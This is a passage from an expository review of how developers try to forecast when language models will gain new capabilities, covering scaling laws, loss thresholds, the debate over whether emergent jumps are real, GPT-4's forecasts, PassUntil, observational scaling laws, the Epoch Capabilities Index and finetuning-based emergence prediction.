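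The theorem also requires the examples to be independent of one another and new cases to come from the same source as the examples, and neither condition holds. Stories published in the same month share a public mood. A thousand of them may teach a model a lot about prose but provide only one example of a mood and the stories that succeeded in it. Moods may change several times a year and vary between countries, so the historical record might contain hundreds of these examples instead of dozens, but a developer can't get many more by buying more tokens.

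The other condition fails because next year's mood comes after the training data. Joubert allows the model new data every year, which it could get through further training or by reading recent news before it writes. The model could learn the mood from that data, but it would still have to learn from older cases how a mood turns into a hit. Nobody knows whether a connection that held in the 1990s still holds, whereas the sum of two numbers is the same every year.

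It is unclear what to count as an example. When Zarechnev trained his small adding networks, he could see that random practice problems contained too few long chains of carries, so he supplied more. A developer teaching a model to write hits could collect short stories, reviews, sales figures or online arguments, but has no similar way to tell which of these the training data has too little of.

### Three objections

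Joubert thinks the whole point of training a language model is to discover algorithms that people could not have formulated, and he doesn't claim that a model can learn a skill only if its algorithm is known. Translation and conversation are good counterexamples to that claim, because language models learned both and nobody had written down a complete algorithm for either. Models may already have some of the skill needed to write a hit short story. The Indian Express' *What AI doesn’t tell you* describes a study in which readers rated three ChatGPT stories as more engaging than three by people, and The Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be* reports unproven suspicions that a model wrote a regional winner of this year's Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Both are far lower standards than writing a runaway hit every year.

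But language models' success at translation doesn't show that anyone could have used a description of the task to calculate when it would happen. Forecasters also have more evidence to use for translation than for hit short stories. Models can learn from millions of human translations, and a good translation of a sentence will still be good next year. Developers can compare a weak model's output with a human translation, track the score as it improves and make a score forecast, which doesn't require a count.

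Once a model writes a hit short story, its developer will know how many parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on. Those numbers would be an upper bound for that training recipe, but they would be available too late to forecast the same capability. The bound would also be very loose, because the model would also translate, write programs and answer exam questions, and nobody could say what share of its parameters went into writing stories. The 1,158-gate circuit was a working solution too, and it was six times larger than necessary. Developers could use the numbers to guess how large a model would need to be for a related task, such as writing a hit song, but they would need to know how much harder the second task is.

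The most practical objection is that editors and writers have rules, such as beginning close to the main event, keeping the story short, and choosing a subject people are already talking about. The gates needed to follow some of these rules are easy to count. To keep a story below 8,000 words, a machine can add 1 to a 13-bit number after each word, which takes 24 gates by the formula in the previous section, plus a few more to compare the total with the limit.

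The rules that are easy to count matter least. No one can write a test for "make the reader care about the character" that would let a forecaster count gates. The forecaster also can't treat the 24 gates as a minimum for the whole skill, because a model that has learned the usual length of a short story may stay under the limit without counting words. Partial rules were more useful for arithmetic, because researchers could check every answer and measure how many sums each rule helped the model get right. Plenty of stories follow all the usual advice and fail, while some hits ignore it, so a forecaster can't tell from a list of ten rules whether those rules cover most of the task or almost none of it.

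### What the argument leaves open

The argument only rules out using a description of the task to calculate how many parameters and how much data a model would need. It doesn't show that the capability is far away, requires an enormous model, or can't be forecast by other means. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* concludes that prediction "may be possible to a limited extent" but seems very hard in general.

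Developers can use a scaling law to forecast a planned model's loss without analysing the task, even though nobody knows a complete procedure for predicting the next token of ordinary text. To forecast indirectly when a model will be able to write a hit short story, they would likewise need something they can measure in existing models that changes in a regular way as models get closer to having the skill.

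## The view that new capabilities cannot be read off smaller models

The most obvious way to predict a new capability is to look at existing models' scores on the task. According to one view, these scores sometimes give no warning that the capability is close.

### Sudden gains

Wei and colleagues popularized this view in 2022 by collecting dozens of cases in which models scored at chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. Many cases used few-shot prompting, where a user puts a few solved examples before a question and the model answers without further training. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and taking exams. Other cases concerned techniques. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, for example, began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

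The thresholds differed widely between models and tasks. On one test of arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. No model succeeded at Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, until Google's PaLM models reached 540 billion.

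The best evidence for this view is the history of the Word in Context benchmark. When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing, its developers suspected its one-directional design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google instead kept the one-directional design and enlarged PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the score jumped. Even GPT-3's developers had misjudged from its flat scores what would raise them.

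Wei and colleagues did not claim that a capability always appears at the same model size. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, possibly because of better training data and changes in architecture. Instruction finetuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, seemed at first to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion. A forecaster therefore has to predict a threshold that also depends on how the model is trained.

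*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these jumps with the smooth fall in loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The threshold is therefore 13 billion parameters if the standard is beating chance, but much higher if the standard is reliable addition. Similarly, increasing a Google model from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of its programs that solved a set problem from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

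Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's loss to a season's average weather and its performance on a single task to the weather on one day, which is much harder to predict. They also noted that developers may not know about a capability until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals it. A forecaster would have to think of the task before predicting when a model will be able to do it.

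### How a smooth loss can hide sudden skills

The weather comparison doesn't explain why the average is so regular. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a mechanism. They assumed that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, which they called quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. Finally, they assumed that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill is

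$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

Here a is a positive constant and ζ(a+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose a missing skill adds the same amount c to the loss on every token that depends on it. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is

$$c\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{c}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and this remaining loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. The second term of the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues has the same form.

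A small case with a = 1 and c = 1 is easy to check by hand, since ζ(2) is about 1.645:

| Skills learned | Loss still removable | Tokens that need the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 in 199 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1 in 16,780 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 1 in 1.65 million |

The losses in the first two rows predict the loss in the third very well, but this calculation does not identify the 900 skills learned in between. Suppose that the 101st skill is adding long numbers and the 102nd is writing limericks. If limericks were instead slightly more common in the text than long sums, the two skills would swap places and every loss in the table would stay the same. Even if a network learned them in the wrong order, its loss while it had only one of them would differ by about 0.0000012, so no measurement of total loss could reveal which one it had learned.

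To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, each with its own three relevant positions. Some versions appeared far more often than others. They trained small networks on this dataset, varying the width and the amount of data. The average loss fell smoothly as scale increased, but on each version the networks failed below a rough scale and succeeded above it. They generally learned the more common versions at smaller scales.

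Real language models fit less neatly. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia models, an open family trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size. On most it fell at several sizes, which they took to mean that most tokens depend on several skills at once. They acknowledged a simpler explanation, that much of what models learn may be gradual. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a 2026 paper, adds support for sudden gains by citing Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed.

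Taken literally, the quantization model does allow a forecast. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text, which gives its place in the order that models learn skills. In the example above, a skill that one token in 100,000 depends on would be about the 247th. A model with room for 100 skills would have to be about two and a half times larger to learn it. This forecast is based on the training text and doesn't use the small model's score on the task, which would be zero.

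Nobody has made the method work for a real capability. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, that the quanta they find often don't correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent. If some skills are prerequisites for others, frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which they are learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Nobody knows which texts teach a model to write a hit short story, so nobody can count how often they appear.

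### Loss thresholds

Total loss can't be used to identify the next skill, but it might still be used to predict when a known skill will appear. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They ran the copies on 12 sets of questions and plotted each copy's scores against its loss.

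The points from all three models fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for longer and a large one trained for less performed alike if their losses were equal. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against compute instead of loss, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance (25% on the English exams, which offer four options) until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

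Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring methods that give no partial credit, so Du and colleagues scored the exams again with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model that always chooses option A with certainty averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both are only guessing, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is not progress on the exam. Du and colleagues found that scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the same threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also reports jumps in the probability of the correct token in other models.

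The result holds for models that share a training corpus, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and an architecture. Loss depends on all three, so a loss of 2.2 in one developer's training run is not equivalent to a loss of 2.2 in another's. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on one public text, with an adjustment for vocabulary size. Studies that compare different model families disagree about how well this works. Patel and colleagues cite one that found a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and scores for 31 models on 12 tests. They found a much weaker correlation for 18 models on harder tests.

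The thresholds have also been tested on fewer models than the claim that equal loss means equal scores. Du and colleagues confirmed that claim on Pythia and Meta's LLaMA models, apart from a few early points in the largest LLaMA run. They could not check the thresholds on either family, because even the largest Pythia model stayed at chance on the hard tests and Meta had not released intermediate copies of LLaMA. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small, controlled experiment. Larger models learned to recall earlier parts of their input after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes did so at about the same loss, except for the smallest model in one case.

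### Whether the jumps deserve the name

Complexity scientists object to calling any of this emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word for systems whose behavior can be predicted from a new, shorter description. Their standard example is water, since an engineer can work with its mass and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. A sudden change is neither required for this kind of emergence nor enough to prove it.

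They compare the jumps in test scores with a computer program that fails until the programmer adds a final control loop. The program then suddenly works, but nobody would call that emergent. They also doubt the comparison with water freezing, because a single quantity, temperature, controls that change, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interdependent parameters and a vast amount of human writing. In their view, to show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find that it had reorganised around a simpler set of variables.

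A possible case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described that representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven. They also say nobody has conclusively verified the assumptions behind claims about sudden jumps, including that the capabilities are new, don't rely on memorised text and are missing from simpler models.

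If they are right, a jump in a score is not evidence that the network has entered a new phase, so it gives no reason to expect more jumps at the next size. Forecasting would still be difficult, because the program with the missing loop still goes from useless to useful, and someone who sees only its failures cannot tell how close it is to working. Krakauer and colleagues accept that nobody knows in advance which tasks models will manage by getting larger and which require a change in the network's structure.

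Their definition would help forecasters if researchers could apply it. A short description that predicts a network's behaviour, as the equations of fluid flow do for water, might also predict what a larger network will do. But researchers know little about whether language models contain structures that allow such a description, and they can look for them only in models that have already been trained.

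### Using a threshold to make a forecast

Someone who knows a task's loss threshold can turn a scaling law into a threshold forecast. The method is to set the predicted loss equal to the threshold and solve for the number of parameters. With the published constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, training on 250 billion tokens and a threshold of 2.2, the answer is

$$N = \left(\frac{406.4}{2.2 - 1.69 - 0.264}\right)^{1/0.34} \approx 2.9 \text{ billion parameters}$$

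Du and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on that many tokens, and it still scored close to chance on all four hard tests. The calculation fails because it combines a formula fitted to one corpus with a threshold measured on another. If the threshold were 2.15, the calculation would give 5.7 billion parameters, so a mismatch of 0.05 in the loss doubles the required model size. Developers can avoid the mismatch by using their own corpus for both, but errors in the fitted formula can still have as large an effect.

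Forecasters still have to find the threshold. Besides the three long runs, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these models' scores on the four hard tests were flat. Nobody could have located the loss threshold of 2.2 from those 28 results, or known that there was one. It was found from runs that had already crossed it, and was then useful for estimating how much compute another model would need to reach the same capability.

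The four tests shared a threshold, but a new task may have a different one. On Wei and colleagues' list, recognising toxic comments appeared at 7.1 billion parameters, while Word in Context took 540 billion. Du and colleagues warn that further scaling may not reveal any new thresholds. For a capability that no model has yet shown, such as writing a hit short story every year, a developer can forecast the next model's loss but has no threshold to compare it with.

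## The view that a smooth curve lies beneath the jumps

Other researchers think that many flat scores conceal steady progress, because the usual scoring methods give a model no credit until its answers are almost entirely right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the best-known version of this argument. If they are right, a forecaster can measure this progress in small models and extend the trend to larger ones.

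### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests use exact match, which accepts an answer only if every token agrees with the reference answer. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent. For an answer of L tokens, the chance of an exact match is p^L. With ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
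|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Each increase of ten points in p removes one wrong token from the average answer. The exact-match score rises by half a point when p goes from 50% to 60%, but by 24 points when p goes from 80% to 90%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with p at 50% would probably score zero, and one with p at 60% would probably score zero or one, so a researcher might conclude that neither could do the task.

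Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to scale through the loss, since p is e raised to the power of minus the loss. If the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then

$$\text{exact match} = p^L = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

where c and a are positive constants. The loss falls smoothly, yet the exact-match score has a flat start and a steep rise, much like the published jumps. The rise looks even sharper if the test has too few questions to detect a low success rate, or if researchers have tested too few large models to fill in the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. One missed carry in 9,999 + 1, for example, can spoil every digit after it.

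### Tests on arithmetic and BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

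They also kept exact match but generated many more test questions. Every model, even the smallest, then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is stronger evidence than the change of metric, because the progress appeared in the same score that had looked flat. But they tested only four models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the tests give little information about how steep the curve is in that gap.

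For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. However, the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found on harder exams remained under the Brier score.

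Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sudden new "ability" appeared for some cutoffs. Chance can produce jumps too. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations in which someone could find a jump.

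The paper claims only that some reported jumps are artefacts, and explicitly allows that models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The suddenness of such abilities is still contested in *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some jumps persist on continuous measures because training runs with different seeds split into successes and failures.

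A smoother metric also doesn't help someone who needs the exact answer. A model that gets 80% of tokens right will copy a ten-token account number correctly about one time in nine, which is too unreliable for most people. At 95% it succeeds three times in five. The threshold is real for the user, even if nothing sudden has happened inside the model. A forecaster can convert the smooth curve into the score the user cares about, but errors grow in the conversion. If the forecast per-token accuracy is 92% and the actual figure is 90%, the forecaster will predict 43% exact matches and the model will get 35%.

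### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of this kind for a very large model. OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably across scales and used small runs to check that the large run was going well.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law in compute, plus a constant, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss matched it closely.

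OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A program passes if it gives the right results on a set of automatic checks called unit tests. With C as the compute, and α and k as positive constants, OpenAI found that the pass rate approximately follows

$$-\text{average}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

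This has the same form as the exact-match formula, with compute in place of parameters. Suppose a small model passes a problem 1% of the time, and a model with ten times the compute passes 5% of the time. The values of −ln(pass rate) are 4.61 and 3.00, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value by 0.65. The forecast for the next two tenfold increases is then 1.95 and 1.27, or pass rates of 14% and 28%. If the second pass rate were really 4%, the forecast for the largest model would be 21%. Small errors in measuring weak models therefore matter a lot when the forecast covers a large range of compute.

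OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information from before training started. The forecasts were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

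OpenAI named Hindsight Neglect as a task that remained hard to predict. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome suggests the opposite. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the downward curve would have predicted a further decline when performance improved.

OpenAI described forecasts only for loss and HumanEval, not for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

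### Counting attempts until success

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a repeatable method for estimating very low success rates. An ordinary test gives a model one attempt per question, so it can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. Their method, PassUntil, has the model keep trying until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r as low as 1 or 2 and capped the attempts at 100,000, or 10,000 for programming problems.

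Stopping so early saves computing time but makes the estimates rough and, on average, too high. If a model's true success rate is 1%, the estimate 1/K averages about 4.7% with r = 1, and 2/K averages about 1.9% with r = 2. A forecast and a result measured in the same way share much of this bias, so comparing them is more reliable than using either number to estimate the true success rate.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and ordinary text. They used the six smaller models in each series to predict how the largest would do on HumanEval, on questions about dates, and on Emoji Movie, where the model must name a film from a plot told in emojis. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average score on a test, and another by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the predictions.

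| Test and training text | Measured score | Forecast from one curve | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline deviation of 0.05% comes from the top row. It is the difference between 5.987% and 5.990%, divided by the measured score. The other three question-by-question forecasts missed by about 3%, 2% and 19%, and the single-curve forecasts by 9% to 21%. All of these forecasts are useful, but the 0.05% was the best of four and was probably partly luck.

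Treating questions separately usually helped because models improve on them at very different speeds. As the models grew from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on one programming problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, it stayed at zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. An average over both mostly reflects the easy problem, and once the models have mastered that problem, the average's earlier curve no longer describes the remaining progress. For hard problems that small models rarely or never solved, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference solution, so their method needs a reference solution for each of these problems.

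The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much compute, whereas OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a factor of at least 1,000 in compute. Hu and colleagues had not tested their method on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

Lucky guesses can also distort measurements of such low success rates. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it" or "big", which small models sometimes produced by accident. For the same reason, the method doesn't yet work on multiple-choice tests, where a quarter of random answers may be right. Scores on these tests are hard to forecast even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities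 that models give to wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It scores a point if the other three have about 23% each, but not if one of them has 40%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the model divides probability among the wrong options.

Even a very low success rate can be useful if a program can check the answers. A model that solves a programming problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and running the unit tests will identify the working program. People can therefore use such a capability well before it shows up in ordinary test scores. Repeated attempts don't help in this way with writing a hit short story, because no program can check before publication whether a story will be a hit.

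### Curves that speed up

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the standard formula, under which a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. They tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five, the graph curved, with performance improving faster and faster as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models failed even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to be sure of the shape. Each task had only 20 test questions.

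People often explain sudden improvement by saying that a task has several steps and the model must get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate on each step follows the standard formula, progress on such a task slows down instead of speeding up, because the easy steps drive the early progress and the hardest step then slows it.

They suggested instead that a network may contain several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines the result. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Circuit A works poorly and improves slowly as the model grows, while circuit B starts out useless and improves quickly. Both follow the standard formula, with −ln(success rate) equal to 5N^−0.1 for A and 50/N for B, where N is the model's size relative to the smallest.

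| Relative size | Circuit A | Circuit B | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.0004% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 3.7% | 46% | 46% |

A curve fitted to the two smallest models matches them well but predicts a score of 3.7% at size 64, where the real score is 46%. More attempts on the small models wouldn't fix this, because their successes all come from circuit A. Hu and colleagues warn that an unknown stronger circuit could push scores above any curve fitted to early progress. They consider their own evidence for the explanation superficial. A formula with two circuits fitted the bent curves better than a formula with one, but it also has more constants to adjust.

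### Predicting one score from others

OpenAI and Hu et al. each had to train a series of models, but Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. For their main analysis, they collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

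Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one of them, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Ruan and colleagues then assumed that a model's score on a new task depends on these three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w_1 S_1 + w_2 S_2 + w_3 S_3 + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three combinations, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the new task's scores. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Within a family of models trained the same way, each S grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

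Ruan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicting the scores of the 30 larger ones. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many small models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so for those they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a mathematics test from the inputs. They could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would rise sharply, and these predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone.

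They also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on multi-step tasks. Programming scores had a large weight in that forecast. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and that September they checked the formulas against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They reported that the predictions for the four emergent tasks held up.

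These are good results, but the predictions for the larger models used those models' own scores on the standard tests. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to estimate the three S values from smaller models in the same family, and the errors in that estimate would carry over into the forecast. The method also requires some existing models to score above chance on the new task. If they all score zero, the data can't determine the weights.

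### One index for many benchmarks

More recent work has reduced the description to one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI models. Their formula is

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

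Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise once capability approaches that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even where they weren't tested on the same ones. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

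Under the formula, steady progress can also produce a jump. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and an α of 4, GPT-4 would score 0.4%, GPT-5 would score 20%, and a model 0.55 units ahead of GPT-5 would score 69%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units each year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67.

Epoch publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On this scale, 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing.

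The trend has been fairly regular, but its slope seems to have changed. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Extrapolating the frontier in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year, probably because developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The break is uncertain, because in simulations with no acceleration the detection method still found one 38% of the time on average.

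To forecast a planned model's capability from its scale, a developer needs to know how much capability rises with compute. From three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. That is about 0.39 units for ten times as much compute, with estimates for the three families ranging from 0.28 to 0.46. These estimates hold for a fixed training recipe. Better recipes added roughly a further 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A developer who plans to change the recipe therefore has an uncertainty about as large as the expected gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

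A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Another Epoch analysis found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at code but weak at vision and mathematics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study, objects that the index isn't tied to any quantity with a meaning outside the benchmarks. The lack of such a tie lets Epoch combine many tests but makes the result harder to interpret, so a forecast of 160 points is not yet a forecast of any particular capability.

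The forecaster needs to know the difficulty of a benchmark that measures the capability, and difficulty is hardest to estimate when no model does well on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Suppose the imaginary benchmark had a difficulty of 4 instead of 3. GPT-4 would score 0.007% instead of 0.4%, and on a test of 100 questions both scores would probably come out as zero. But if models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach 50% almost two years later.

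## Making small models show a capability early

The score forecasts so far, including those made with PassUntil, rely on models that can already do a task occasionally. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the harder problem of making a threshold forecast when every available model is still at chance, which they called emergence prediction. They give the weak models extra training on the task and measure how much each one needs.

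### Finetuning weak models

Finetuning, unlike few-shot prompting, changes a model's parameters by training it further on solved examples, usually hundreds or thousands. Snell and colleagues found that a model too weak to do a task from a prompt may do it after finetuning. With more examples, even weaker models beat chance.

They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with four tests. One was the MMLU exam set. Of the others, GSM8K has school mathematics word problems, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and CoLA asks whether an English sentence is grammatical. The procedure has five steps:

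1. Collect copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, and record the loss of each.
2. Finetune every copy on all the training examples, then separately on a half, a quarter and so on, down to a few hundred examples.
3. Test each finetuned copy on new questions. For each amount of data, scores stay flat until the loss has fallen to a certain value, and then they rise.
4. Fit a formula for how that value changes with the amount of data.
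5. Extend the formula down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss tend to score alike, so copies of one model saved during training can stand in for models of different sizes. Snell and colleagues confirmed that this tendency holds after finetuning. The forecaster needs only one small training run and many finetuning runs, which take much less compute.

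### The emergence law

For a fixed amount of finetuning data, Snell and colleagues describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then turns upwards:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score of a model that cannot do the task, and A sets how fast scores rise after the turn. E is the loss at which the turn comes, or the point of emergence. A higher E means that a weaker model can begin to do the task. The emergence law then gives E as a function of D, the number of finetuning examples:

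$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

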